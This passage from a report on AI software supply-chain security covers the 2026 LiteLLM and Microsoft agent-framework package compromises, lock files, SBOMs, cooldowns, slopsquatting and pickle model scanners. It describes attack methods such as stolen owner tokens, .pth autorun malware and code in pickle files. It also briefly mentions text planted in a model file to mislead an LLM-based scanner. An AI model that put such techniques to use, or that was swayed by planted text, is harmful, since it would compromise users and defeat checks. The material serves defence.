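Since November 2024 the workflow has also been able to upload attestations, which it signs through Sigstore under the same identity. PyPI accepts SLSA provenance and a simpler publish attestation, which records that the registered publisher uploaded a file with a given hash. PyPI checks at upload that the signer matches the publisher. Python's usual installer, pip, does not normally repeat this check, so users who want it have to run a separate tool and supply the expected repository.

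Trusted publishing protects against a stolen PyPI token but makes it more important to secure the GitHub account. Anyone who can change the registered workflow and satisfy its approval rules can publish the package, and the owner of a GitHub organisation can usually change both the workflow and the rules.

### How LiteLLM came to sign malware

According to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*, the company paused new releases after the March attack until it had stronger controls. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account, reports that LiteLLM moved the release workflow to a separate repository and appears to have adopted trusted publishing. The October attacker did not need a PyPI token.

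The fullest account, the maintainers' *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that lets AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and noted that the exposed keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit is a poor substitute for revoking a key, because people may already have copied the file and GitHub can keep the old version reachable by its identifier.

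On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The agents needed only permission to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had that owner's permissions. It came from a login that had already passed two-factor authentication, and GitHub lets such tokens make sensitive changes without a second confirmation.

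The attacker then added commits to internal repositories to run workflows that sent out any secrets they could read. These workflows gave the attacker the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, along with keys to other internal systems. Zanki (2026) reports in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* that such workflows ran 11 days before the release. An alert on unfamiliar workflows could have given LiteLLM more than a week to respond.

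Next, the attacker prepared a change that made the release repository fetch the package from a malicious repository. Few people could approve changes there, and the attacker could not get their approval, so he or she used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and push the change. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

The pipeline published the malicious version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had frozen the PyPI release by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because it was early morning on the US west coast and the team had to wake the people with access to that registry. The image tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to the malicious version, so it could reach users who had never asked for 1.107.0.

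*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the package added three files that ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. The files stole cloud credentials, login keys and browser passwords, and checked every hour for new code to run. The malware also searched the single database where LiteLLM's proxy server stores a team's keys to many AI providers.

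*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), published by The Record, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release. Automated builds and security scanners also download packages, often repeatedly, so this figure does not measure the number of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. PyPI had frozen the release almost three hours earlier, but users who had already installed it still needed to replace their keys. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin's article appeared on 26 October.

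### Which controls held

| Control | What happened | Could it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | It worked normally and signed the malicious release | No, because the attacker controlled what the pipeline built |
| Review of changes to the release repository | It blocked the first attempt, then the attacker switched it off with the owner's token | Yes, if the owner's token could not override it |
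| Two-person approval | It remained in force, but the attacker supplied both identities | Only if at least one approval needed something the attacker could not steal remotely |
| Hardware-bound approval | LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week | Possibly, depending on where the rule was enforced |
| Provenance checks by users | There is no evidence that users' checks blocked the release | Yes, if the record included the true source and users compared it with the expected one |

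Normally, only an authorised engineer can start a LiteLLM release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office must approve it. That week the company wanted to publish more often and add fixes to older versions, so it let any two engineers start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang argue that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the hardware requirement anyway. They are probably right about a rule stored in GitHub's settings, since the attacker disabled other restrictions that way.

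A hardware requirement can also be enforced outside GitHub. If signing or uploading the package had required a key held on a device in the office, the attacker could not have bypassed that requirement by changing a GitHub setting. A requirement enforced within GitHub would have been weaker, but the attacker would still have had to make another visible change to the rules. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used separate stolen identities to avoid leaving such traces in the audit log.

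### Whether provenance exposed the malicious repository

It is unclear whether the published provenance for 1.107.0 named the malicious repository. After the March attack, LiteLLM announced that it was adding SLSA provenance so that users could verify that a release came from the company, but this plan does not show what provenance accompanied the October release. Verifying that a release came from LiteLLM was also too narrow an aim, because the malicious release did come from LiteLLM's pipeline.

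If the pipeline used GitHub's standard attestation tool, the record probably named the legitimate release repository, because the workflow ran there. A user who checked only the workflow's identity would have accepted the package.

Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed more. Singh found one injected line in the package's build configuration that set the build tool to copy in a folder named "cook". No public commit in LiteLLM's main repository contained that line. The release also did not match its own version tag. The tagged commit gave the version as 1.108.0, and most of the packaged source came from a commit made almost two hours later.

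Such a comparison is hard to automate. Four other configuration files also differed from the public source, and Singh found the same harmless edit in legitimate releases, so a strict comparison would have rejected those too. LiteLLM could make the check practical by committing those edits before the build. Any remaining difference would then deserve attention.

Before the attack, LiteLLM signed every container image with the same stored key, according to the release notes in *pypi litellm 1.93.0*. It replaced that key on 23 October and announced keyless signing on 15 November. Keyless signing reduces the danger of a stolen key, but the October attacker could make the pipeline sign without stealing one. The verification command in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* for 4 December accepts a signature from the release workflow on the release repository's main branch. A workflow repointed to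 malicious code could still produce that signature, so users also need to check the source.

### A checklist for the release pipeline

A company that publishes packages or models can work through these steps in order. The early steps limit what an intruder can reach, and the later ones help when an intruder gets past those limits.

1. Isolate the signing identity. Keep the release workflow in its own repository, with very few people able to change it. Run the signing in a separate job that receives the finished file and executes none of the project's tests or dependencies. On PyPI, register only that workflow and a protected environment. For models, let the training cluster hand over the weights without giving researchers' everyday accounts the power to sign them.

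2. Scope and rotate tokens. Give every tool its own account, restricted to the repositories it uses. An AI agent that proposes code changes needs to push a branch and open a request for review. It does not need to edit workflow files, and it should never run on an owner's token. Use tokens that expire within hours where possible, and make release secrets unavailable to workflows on other branches. After an exposure, replace the token the same day and then try the old one, to confirm that it no longer works. That last test takes a minute and would have caught LiteLLM's mistake in May.

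3. Protect approval rules from owners. Reserve owner accounts for administration and keep their tokens out of automated tools. Put the final approval in a system that a GitHub owner cannot reconfigure, such as a signing service that requires a hardware key. Send alerts about rule changes to a separate account, and hold releases for a day after any such change. The delay is awkward when a security fix is urgent, so write an emergency procedure in advance and keep the hardware key in it.

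4. Verify provenance against an expected source. Before publication, have an independent job confirm that the code came from an approved commit in the expected repository. The release workflow should not be able to edit that job or its list of approved repositories. Compare the files in the finished package with those in the previous release too, since an unexplained file that runs at every Python start is a good reason to stop. Users should store the expected builder, workflow and source in their own configuration and refuse a package whose provenance omits any of them.

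5. Rehearse revocation. Keep a list of every credential, the systems it opens and at least two people who can replace it. Then practise withdrawing a release from every registry at five in the morning, and time it. Include the signature in the exercise: a keyless workflow identity may have signed hundreds of good releases as well as the bad one, so the company has to publish the bad file's hash and customers have to block it. Customers need a rehearsal of their own. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, asks whether a company could list the systems that used such a component and the keys it would need to change. Staff should also practise the order of the clean-up. With LiteLLM 1.107.0 they had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling the package, because pip is itself a Python program and starting it would have run the malware again.

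## Checking software dependencies

A team that installs other people's packages can choose which versions to install and when, and it can arrange to hear quickly when one turns out to be bad, even though it can't control how the maintainers protect their keys.

Honest mistakes, like the flaw in Log4j, and deliberate malware, like LiteLLM's October release, need different tools:

| | Flaw in an honest package | Malicious package |
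|---|---|---|
| When people find it | Often years after release | Usually within hours or days |
| When the harm starts | When an attacker learns of the flaw and can reach it | On installation, or the next time Python starts |
| Main tools | SBOM, vulnerability database, reachability analysis | Locked hashes, malware screening, a delay before upgrading |
| Response | Install the fixed version | Rebuild the machine and replace every key the package could read |

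Upgrading quickly fixes accidental flaws sooner but increases the risk of installing a malicious release. A team therefore has to decide which updates to install at once and which to delay for a few days.

### Resolving and locking the tree

The appliance company's engineers might name a dozen packages that their assistant uses directly, each with a loose requirement such as "LiteLLM, version 1.80 or later". The installer picks a version of each package, reads what that version needs, and repeats this until it has the full dependency tree. The result changes as maintainers publish new versions. It also varies with the operating system, the Python version and sometimes the graphics hardware, so the engineers should resolve the tree in a clean environment that matches the production server.

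They then save the result in a lock file, which fixes the version and hash of every package in the tree:

```
pip-compile --generate-hashes requirements.in
pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
```

The first command resolves the dependency tree and writes the lock file. The second installs from that file and stops if a download has the wrong hash. The newer installer uv does the same with `uv lock` and `uv sync --locked`. Many developers use `pip freeze` for this purpose, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the command's output is not a lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

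The hashes matter because a maintainer can add files to a release after publishing it, for example a build for another type of processor. Someone with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release in the same way. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. The programmer Simon Willison quotes PyPI's July 2026 announcement, which mentions no known abuse of the loophole. Locked hashes also protect users during the first 14 days, when PyPI still accepts new files.

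Library developers usually keep their version requirements loose, because two libraries that require different versions of a third cannot be installed in the same environment. The lock file therefore belongs with the finished application. The tools that build and test the application should have their own lock file, since they often run on systems that hold the publishing keys.

### The March 2026 LiteLLM compromise

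LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, without pinning it to a specific version. Attackers had compromised Trivy. LiteLLM gives two further causes: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing packages. The malicious copy of Trivy could therefore read those credentials.

On 24 March someone uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. Both contained code that stole credentials. In 1.82.7 the code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also included a .pth file, a configuration file that Python reads every time it starts and that can contain code. Installing that version was enough to expose a machine, as with the October release.

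Published accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Willison cites a separate count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best, since its own staff carried out the quarantine. A team checking whether it was affected should still use the widest window, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, which comes from LiteLLM's advice to users.

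PyPI used its download count to estimate how many users had no lock. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 260,000 times in 152 minutes. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000 downloads, so PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installations were fetching the newest version. The estimate is rough, because traffic varies during the day and one busy build server can account for hundreds of downloads.

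Many of those users may not have known that they depended on LiteLLM. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that required it, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the company had pinned that image's dependencies to specific versions.

An SBOM of LiteLLM would not have revealed the danger because Trivy was part of the pipeline, not the product, so build tools need their own inventory. After the attack, LiteLLM began pinning the versions of its pipeline tools and planned to wait before upgrading them.

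### Listing the components and matching them

With the tree locked, the pipeline can generate an SBOM for each release. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and most scanners read both. An entry for one package might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Name and version | litellm 1.82.6 |
| Package URL | pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6 |
| SHA-256 | 164a3ef3e19f309e… |
| Required by | assistant 2.4 |

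The package URL is a standard identifier that includes the registry, so a scanner can identify which of several packages called "litellm" the entry refers to. It's best to generate the SBOM from the finished container and compare it with the lock file, because anything the lock file doesn't list came in some other way, often with the base image. An AIBOM also lists models and datasets.

A scanner such as OSV-Scanner or pip-audit then looks up each component in a vulnerability database. OSV, a free database that covers many programming languages, lists the affected versions for each flaw and often the version that fixes it. It also has records of malicious packages, whose identifiers begin with "MAL".

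Python packages often contain compiled C libraries that appear in neither the package's requirements nor the lock file. A scanner that reads only the Python package information will not check these libraries, so it can miss even known flaws in them.

### Deciding which findings matter

A large application can have hundreds of known flaws at once, and most of them may pose little danger. The published severity score describes a flaw in general, so the team also has to check whether its own program runs the flawed code, whether an outsider can supply the input that triggers the flaw, and whether attackers are already exploiting it.

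Reachability analysis deals with the first of these. A tool maps which functions call which others, then looks for a path from the points where the program receives requests to the flawed function. Suppose an image library has a flaw in its TIFF reader, and the assistant is meant to accept only customers' photographs in JPEG format. An attacker could still reach the flaw by renaming a TIFF file and uploading it as a JPEG, because many image libraries choose a reader by inspecting the file's contents. The engineers can close the path by configuring the library to accept only JPEG data.

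Python programs are hard to map in this way because they can look up a function by name while running or load plug-ins that the tool doesn't detect. If the tool finds no path, the team can lower the finding's priority but shouldn't close it. Upgrading the dependency is often quicker than deciding whether the upgrade is necessary.

The team can publish its conclusions in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, which accompanies the SBOM and marks each flaw as affecting the product, not affecting it, fixed or under investigation. A change to the program can make an earlier conclusion wrong. For example, if the company later lets customers upload scanned manuals, someone has to recheck the TIFF flaw.

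Reachability analysis does not help against malware that runs when Python starts. A team that finds a package containing such malware should assume that the malware ran.

### How malicious packages get in

A company may keep private packages on its own server and fetch the rest from a public registry. If an attacker uploads a package to the public registry under the name of a private one, the installer may choose the public copy, particularly if it has a higher version number. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

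PyTorch suffered a dependency confusion attack in December 2022. Its nightly test builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and for about five days pip installed that one instead for Linux users of the nightly builds. It collected system information, login keys and other files from users' home directories. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. The stable releases were unaffected.

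Attackers still use dependency confusion. OSV's *MAL-2026-3322* (2026) describes a campaign in May whose packages imitated internal tools at Microsoft, Google Cloud and PayPal, with version numbers such as 99.9 so that installers would choose them over the private packages. The main defence is to set the installer to fetch each private package only from a specified server. Pip's option for adding a second server does not do this, because pip gives both servers equal priority.

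Other attackers use typosquatting: they register a name one or two letters different from that of a popular package and wait for someone to mistype it. Lock files protect against typos during later installations, but not against a typo in the original list of requirements, so someone should review each name when it first appears in the lock file.

#### Names invented by coding models

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In an attack developers call slopsquatting, an attacker can ask a model for code, note the package names it invents and publish malware under those names.

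Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024 to measure how often the code refers to invented packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The study collected 205,474 different invented names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The open model was now no worse than the commercial ones, but the best result was about the same as the best from 2024. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those names could reach users of every model tested.

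Churilov tested models that answered from memory, and a coding agent that looks packages up in the registry may do better. All the questions came from the earlier study, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. Earlier versions of his paper reported higher rates, partly because he counted correct code as wrong when a package and the module inside it had different names.

Attackers have been slow to exploit invented package names. Of 2,282 names that the models invented, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Defenders and researchers also register such names. The models also recommended at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed because they contained malware.

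Checking that a package exists is too weak a test. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the package names invented by small models running on users' own machines already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. An agent should be able to propose a package but not install one outside the lock file. A reviewer can then check the package's age, its source repository and who else uses it.

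#### Hijacked projects and Microsoft's Agent Framework

The attacks above require somebody to install the wrong package, but an attacker who takes over a real project can deliver malware even to users who install the right one. Willison summarises a survey by Filippo Valsorda of 18 such compromises from 2024 and 2025. Five began with phishing and about five with stolen long-lived credentials. Four exploited build workflows that outsiders could trigger, three followed a handover to an untrustworthy maintainer, and one used an expired internet domain.

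On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, reports that version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. Both were gone by 21:30. According to *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (KBY Technologies, 2026), the second version appeared after the first had been cleaned up, so removing the first release had not ended the attacker's access. The attacker had also renamed the files, so a search for only the first version's file names would have missed the second.

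The malware used a .pth file, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 had. It looked mainly for keys to Microsoft's Azure cloud and to build pipelines, and it searched the memory settings of up to 300 other running programs for more keys. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that a loose requirement such as "1.26 or later" was enough to install it.

The damage may have been small. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 200 in a normal 50 minutes. The attacker sent the stolen data to a free web service that accepts at most 100 messages per address. Read and his colleagues at Wiz confirmed that it captured no more than 50 messages. However, a single message could contain the keys to a company's whole cloud account.

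KBY Technologies reported that Microsoft had not explained the hijack by 22 November. Read found signs that someone had uploaded the files directly to PyPI. Microsoft's source repository had no release numbered 1.26.1, and the uploaded release lacked the source archive and matching version of the framework's core package that genuine releases include. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft advises users to rebuild affected environments and renew any credentials that may have leaked.

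A package version with no matching source release is a useful warning sign. Willison noticed this in the March attack on LiteLLM and in an attack a week later on Axios, a JavaScript package with 101 million weekly downloads. Checking for this sign would not have exposed the October LiteLLM release, which came through the project's own pipeline and had a version tag.

### Screening for malicious packages

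Automatic detectors scan packages for warning signs such as code that runs during installation, disguised text, or commands that read password files and contact an unknown server. Because nearly all packages are harmless, even a small error rate means that most alarms are false.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious packages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A company uses it to screen 100,000 packages, of which 10 are malicious:

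- Correct alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Total: about 1,009 alarms, of which 9, or 0.9%, are right

An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alarm would need about 168 hours to find those nine packages, and the tenth would still go undetected.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues tested a detector on 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days (*One Detector Fits All*, 2025). With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the detector raised 246 correct alarms and 1,210 false ones, so about one alarm in six was correct. It missed 108 malicious releases. The share of correct alarms was higher than in the example because about 0.3% of the releases were malicious, instead of 0.01%.

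The detector found 69% of the malicious releases on PyPI, compared with about 95% in a standard test collection. The true share may be lower still, because Montaruli and colleagues identified malicious releases from public databases and by examining those that their detectors flagged, so they counted any malware missed by both as harmless.

Users can adjust how readily a detector flags releases. In a second trial on PyPI, Montaruli and colleagues cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. The detector then found 2.48 malicious releases a day with only 2.18 false alarms, but over the 37 days it caught only about 92 of the 216 malicious releases in the data. A registry with few staff may have to accept missing that many to keep false alarms low. PyPI abandoned an earlier scanning trial after two years because it produced too many false alarms.

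A company has an easier task because it needs to screen only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues monitored 1,596 packages for a multinational company at a false-alarm rate of 10%. This produced an average of 1.24 false alarms a day, since only a few of the packages had a new release on any given day. Screening upgrades before they enter the lock file keeps the number of false alarms small, and the reviewer can compare each upgrade with the previous version, as a publisher should before release.

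### Waiting before an upgrade

Users can avoid most short-lived attacks by not installing a release until it has been public for a few days. Developers call this delay a cooldown.

Suppose a malicious release is available for 104 minutes, about as long as LiteLLM's October release was on PyPI. A team whose builds install the newest packages every 15 minutes would install the malware about seven times (104 ÷ 15 ≈ 6.9). A team that installs only releases that are at least 24 hours old would avoid it, because the release would no longer be available by then.

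More generally, if a release stays up for a time *T*, the team waits for a time *d*, and builds start at intervals of *i*:

affected builds ≈ max(0, *T* − *d*) ÷ *i*

How well a cooldown works depends almost entirely on how fast somebody else finds the malware. If nobody notices it for ten days, a three-day cooldown still leaves seven days of exposure, or 672 builds at the same pace.

Malicious releases have usually been found quickly so far. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. Both reviews cover attacks that people noticed, which favours those found quickly. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most Linux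 systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024 and would have outlasted any ordinary cooldown.

#### Setting the delay

Most installers now support cooldowns. For uv, a three-day delay takes two lines in the project's pyproject.toml file:

```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

Pip has had an equivalent setting, `uploaded-prior-to`, since version 26.1 in April 2026, and npm has had one since February. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing upgrades, has by default waited three days before proposing a new release, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). This delay applies only to Dependabot's own proposals, so a developer who runs `pip install` directly needs the delay in pip as well.

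Few projects had chosen an update delay before it became the default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had set one. Most of the 135 chose seven days. Another project had written "default" where the tool expected "default-days", so it had no delay. The setting is worth testing by requesting a package released the day before.

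#### What the delay costs

A cooldown also delays bug fixes and security patches, as insanitybit (2025) objects in *on dependency cooldowns*. insanitybit also doubts that the delay is effective, but that doubt is hard to sustain after the incidents of 2026, at least for attacks on popular packages. Late patches are still a real and growing risk. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* warns that AI tools make it easier to turn a published fix into a working attack, so attacks now arrive within hours of the fix and sometimes before it.

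The usual approach, and Dependabot's default, is to delay ordinary upgrades but not security fixes. This works only if someone has published an advisory for the fix, because otherwise the tool can't distinguish it from any other upgrade. Staff can catch some of the fixes it misses by following the release notes of the few packages that face the internet.

The exception should cover one package at a time. If an engineer sets pip's delay to zero to install a fix, the setting applies to everything that command installs, including new indirect dependencies. With uv, the engineer can exempt a single package and keep the delay for the others.

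Malware can still be discovered if everyone waits to install new releases, because security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear. One was already studying the first malicious Agent Framework release when the second came out 33 minutes later. Users also help discover malware, and sent PyPI 13 reports during the March attack on LiteLLM.

A sensible policy for most teams is to wait three days before installing ordinary upgrades, but to install fixes that match a scanner's finding without a waiting period. Someone should still review the changes in an urgent fix before installing it. A team whose build servers hold valuable keys could wait seven days for ordinary upgrades, since these rarely bring much benefit in their first week.

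### Checking again after release

Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that a delay doesn't protect against accidental flaws in packages that are already public. The flaw behind Log4Shell had been in Log4j for eight years when researchers disclosed it. A company should therefore keep the SBOM of every release still in use and check each one against the vulnerability databases every day. The check takes a few minutes and doesn't require rebuilding anything.

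A search for a malicious package starts with the SBOMs of finished products but has to go further, because the package may have run on a developer's laptop or in a test that never led to a release. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the two bad versions. A company with its own package cache also has to delete the file there, because the cache may keep supplying it after PyPI has removed it.

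### Legal duties to keep an SBOM

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted, will make SBOMs compulsory from 11 December 2027 for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must document their products' components in a common machine-readable format. They must give the SBOM to the authorities on a reasoned request, but do not have to publish it. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

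The SBOM has to cover only "top-level dependencies", the packages that a product uses directly. A manufacturer could therefore meet the requirement without knowing that its product includes a package like Log4j several layers down. Generating the SBOM from the lock file captures the full dependency tree with the same effort.

Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. These deadlines also cover products that were on the market before the act. A company without an SBOM may struggle to identify in time which of its products contain the flawed component.

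The act would apply to the appliance company if it sold a connected oven in the EU, and it would also cover the assistant if the oven needed it for one of its functions. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that only answers questions on the company's website. The act also exempts open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

The United States has no general SBOM law. Since 2023, manufacturers have had to include an SBOM when they apply for approval of a medical device that can connect to the internet. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew its common rules on secure development of software sold to the federal government. Each agency now sets its own requirements and can still ask for an SBOM in a contract.

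## Checking model files and where a model came from

An SBOM covers the packages around a model, but the model file needs its own checks. Opening the file can run hidden code, and the weights may not come from the model named on the download page.

### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most of them create plain data such as numbers and lists. Others import a function by name and call it, which lets pickle save objects as complicated as a neural network. An attacker can use the same instructions to import a function that runs system commands. Python then runs the attacker's command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model, and the model may work normally afterwards.

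PyTorch saves its .pt, .pth and .bin files with pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of open models used pickle in 2023. The two figures cover different sets of models, but publishers of new models seem to be moving away from pickle.

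Many developers have moved to safetensors, a format that has no instructions for calling functions. A safetensors file starts with a header listing the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights themselves. The loader copies them into memory, so a malicious file could run code only by exploiting a bug in the loader. GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, also holds only data, although that data can include a prompt template.

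For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch has a restricted loader that accepts only a short list of functions. Version 2.6, released in January 2025, made this loader the default and fixed a flaw that let a crafted file run code despite the restriction. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that 219 of 1,426 repositories with pickled models have files that use functions this loader rejects. Users can load these models by turning off the restriction, but that also removes the protection.

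#### Custom loading code

A model's weights need code that arranges them into a network. Transformers, a popular library for running language models, includes this code for common designs. The publisher of a new design can put Python files in the model's repository, and the library will download and run them if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. These files run with the user's permissions, so storing the weights as safetensors doesn't protect against them. Unless the user also specifies an exact revision of the repository, the library may run code that the publisher changed after someone reviewed it.

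Users, model hubs and publishers can each easily assume that someone else has checked the code. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), users trust the hub's interface and default settings, the hub relies on publishers to follow safe practices, and publishers rely on the hub to isolate and verify code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports previously unknown flaws that allowed code to run even in frameworks with settings advertised as secure. A team should therefore first load an unfamiliar model on a machine with no credentials or network access, whatever the model's format.

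### What file scanners catch and miss

A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It finds the functions the file would import and compares them with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. This catches a file that openly imports a function for running system commands. Hugging Face runs several scanners on the models it hosts and displays their warnings.

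Qin and colleagues tested three established scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that the scanner could not read, which makes ModelScan's results look better than they were. It marked seven malicious files as safe, and the published figures imply that it gave no result for another nine. A team that treated a missing result as a pass would have accepted 16 of the 92 malicious files.

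Most false alarms arise because you can't tell from a function's name what it is being used for. YOLO image-recognition models, for example, use the Python function `getattr` to rebuild ordinary parts of the network, but attackers can use it too. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 files that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe in the popular repositories and found nothing malicious.

DITTO traces how a file would use each suspicious function and uses a language model to judge whether that use is normal. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the older scanners. The results depend heavily on the language model. The default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missed none of the 92 malicious files, but GPT-4.1-nano missed 24. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried one such attack, which failed, but a single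 attempt is weak evidence. They also assembled the test files themselves, so DITTO may do worse on attacks that other people invent.

A scanner can miss code packaged in a way that the framework can open but the scanner cannot. It can also miss harm from a combination of steps that each look innocent. A pickle scanner does not review the custom Python files beside the model, and it cannot find a backdoor in the weights. Finding a backdoor requires testing the model's behaviour or the weights.

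### How flagged models spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied how developers use models that a scanner has flagged. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had listed by January 2026 for unsafe loading, suspected backdoors or unsafe operations while running. They searched public code on GitHub for the exact model names, used Hugging Face's base-model tags to find fine-tuned versions, and searched Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts.

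| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Base models for fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which used safetensors.

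Fine-tuning does not normally copy malicious pickle instructions, because the training software loads the parent model's weights and then writes a new file. However, loading the parent file runs the malicious code on the developer's machine. A backdoor in the weights themselves can survive fine-tuning.

Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 Python files to see how developers load these models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a check of the model's hash or signature. They found 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model, and judged that the loading method could trigger the reported problem in 553 of them. In 48 places the code explicitly allowed the model's custom code to run.

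These figures probably overstate the danger. A model's name in a file does not prove that the program loads it, and the most frequently referenced model is one that Hugging Face provides for software tests. Nguyen and colleagues count a PyTorch call as unprotected if it doesn't specify the restricted loader, although recent versions use that loader by default. Some flags are also wrong. Qin and colleagues judged the flagged model with the most fine-tuned descendants, Ultralytics' YOLO11, to be harmless. On the other hand, the search could not cover private code or detect names that a program assembles while running.

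The study gives better evidence that warnings fail to reach the people who need them. Hugging Face shows the warning on the model's page, but a developer whose program downloads the model automatically may never visit that page. Warning the users of fine-tuned versions as well requires a record of which model each version was made from.

### What an AIBOM records

An AIBOM is meant to be that record. CycloneDX and SPDX both have fields for models and datasets:

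| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An ancestor in the model's "pedigree" | A "descendant of" link to another package |
| Datasets | Dataset entries in the model card | A "trained on" link to a dataset package |
| Licence | Licence entries for the model | Separate links for the declared licence and the one a reviewer concluded |
| Training settings | The learning approach, with an optional description of the workflow | Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and notes on training |

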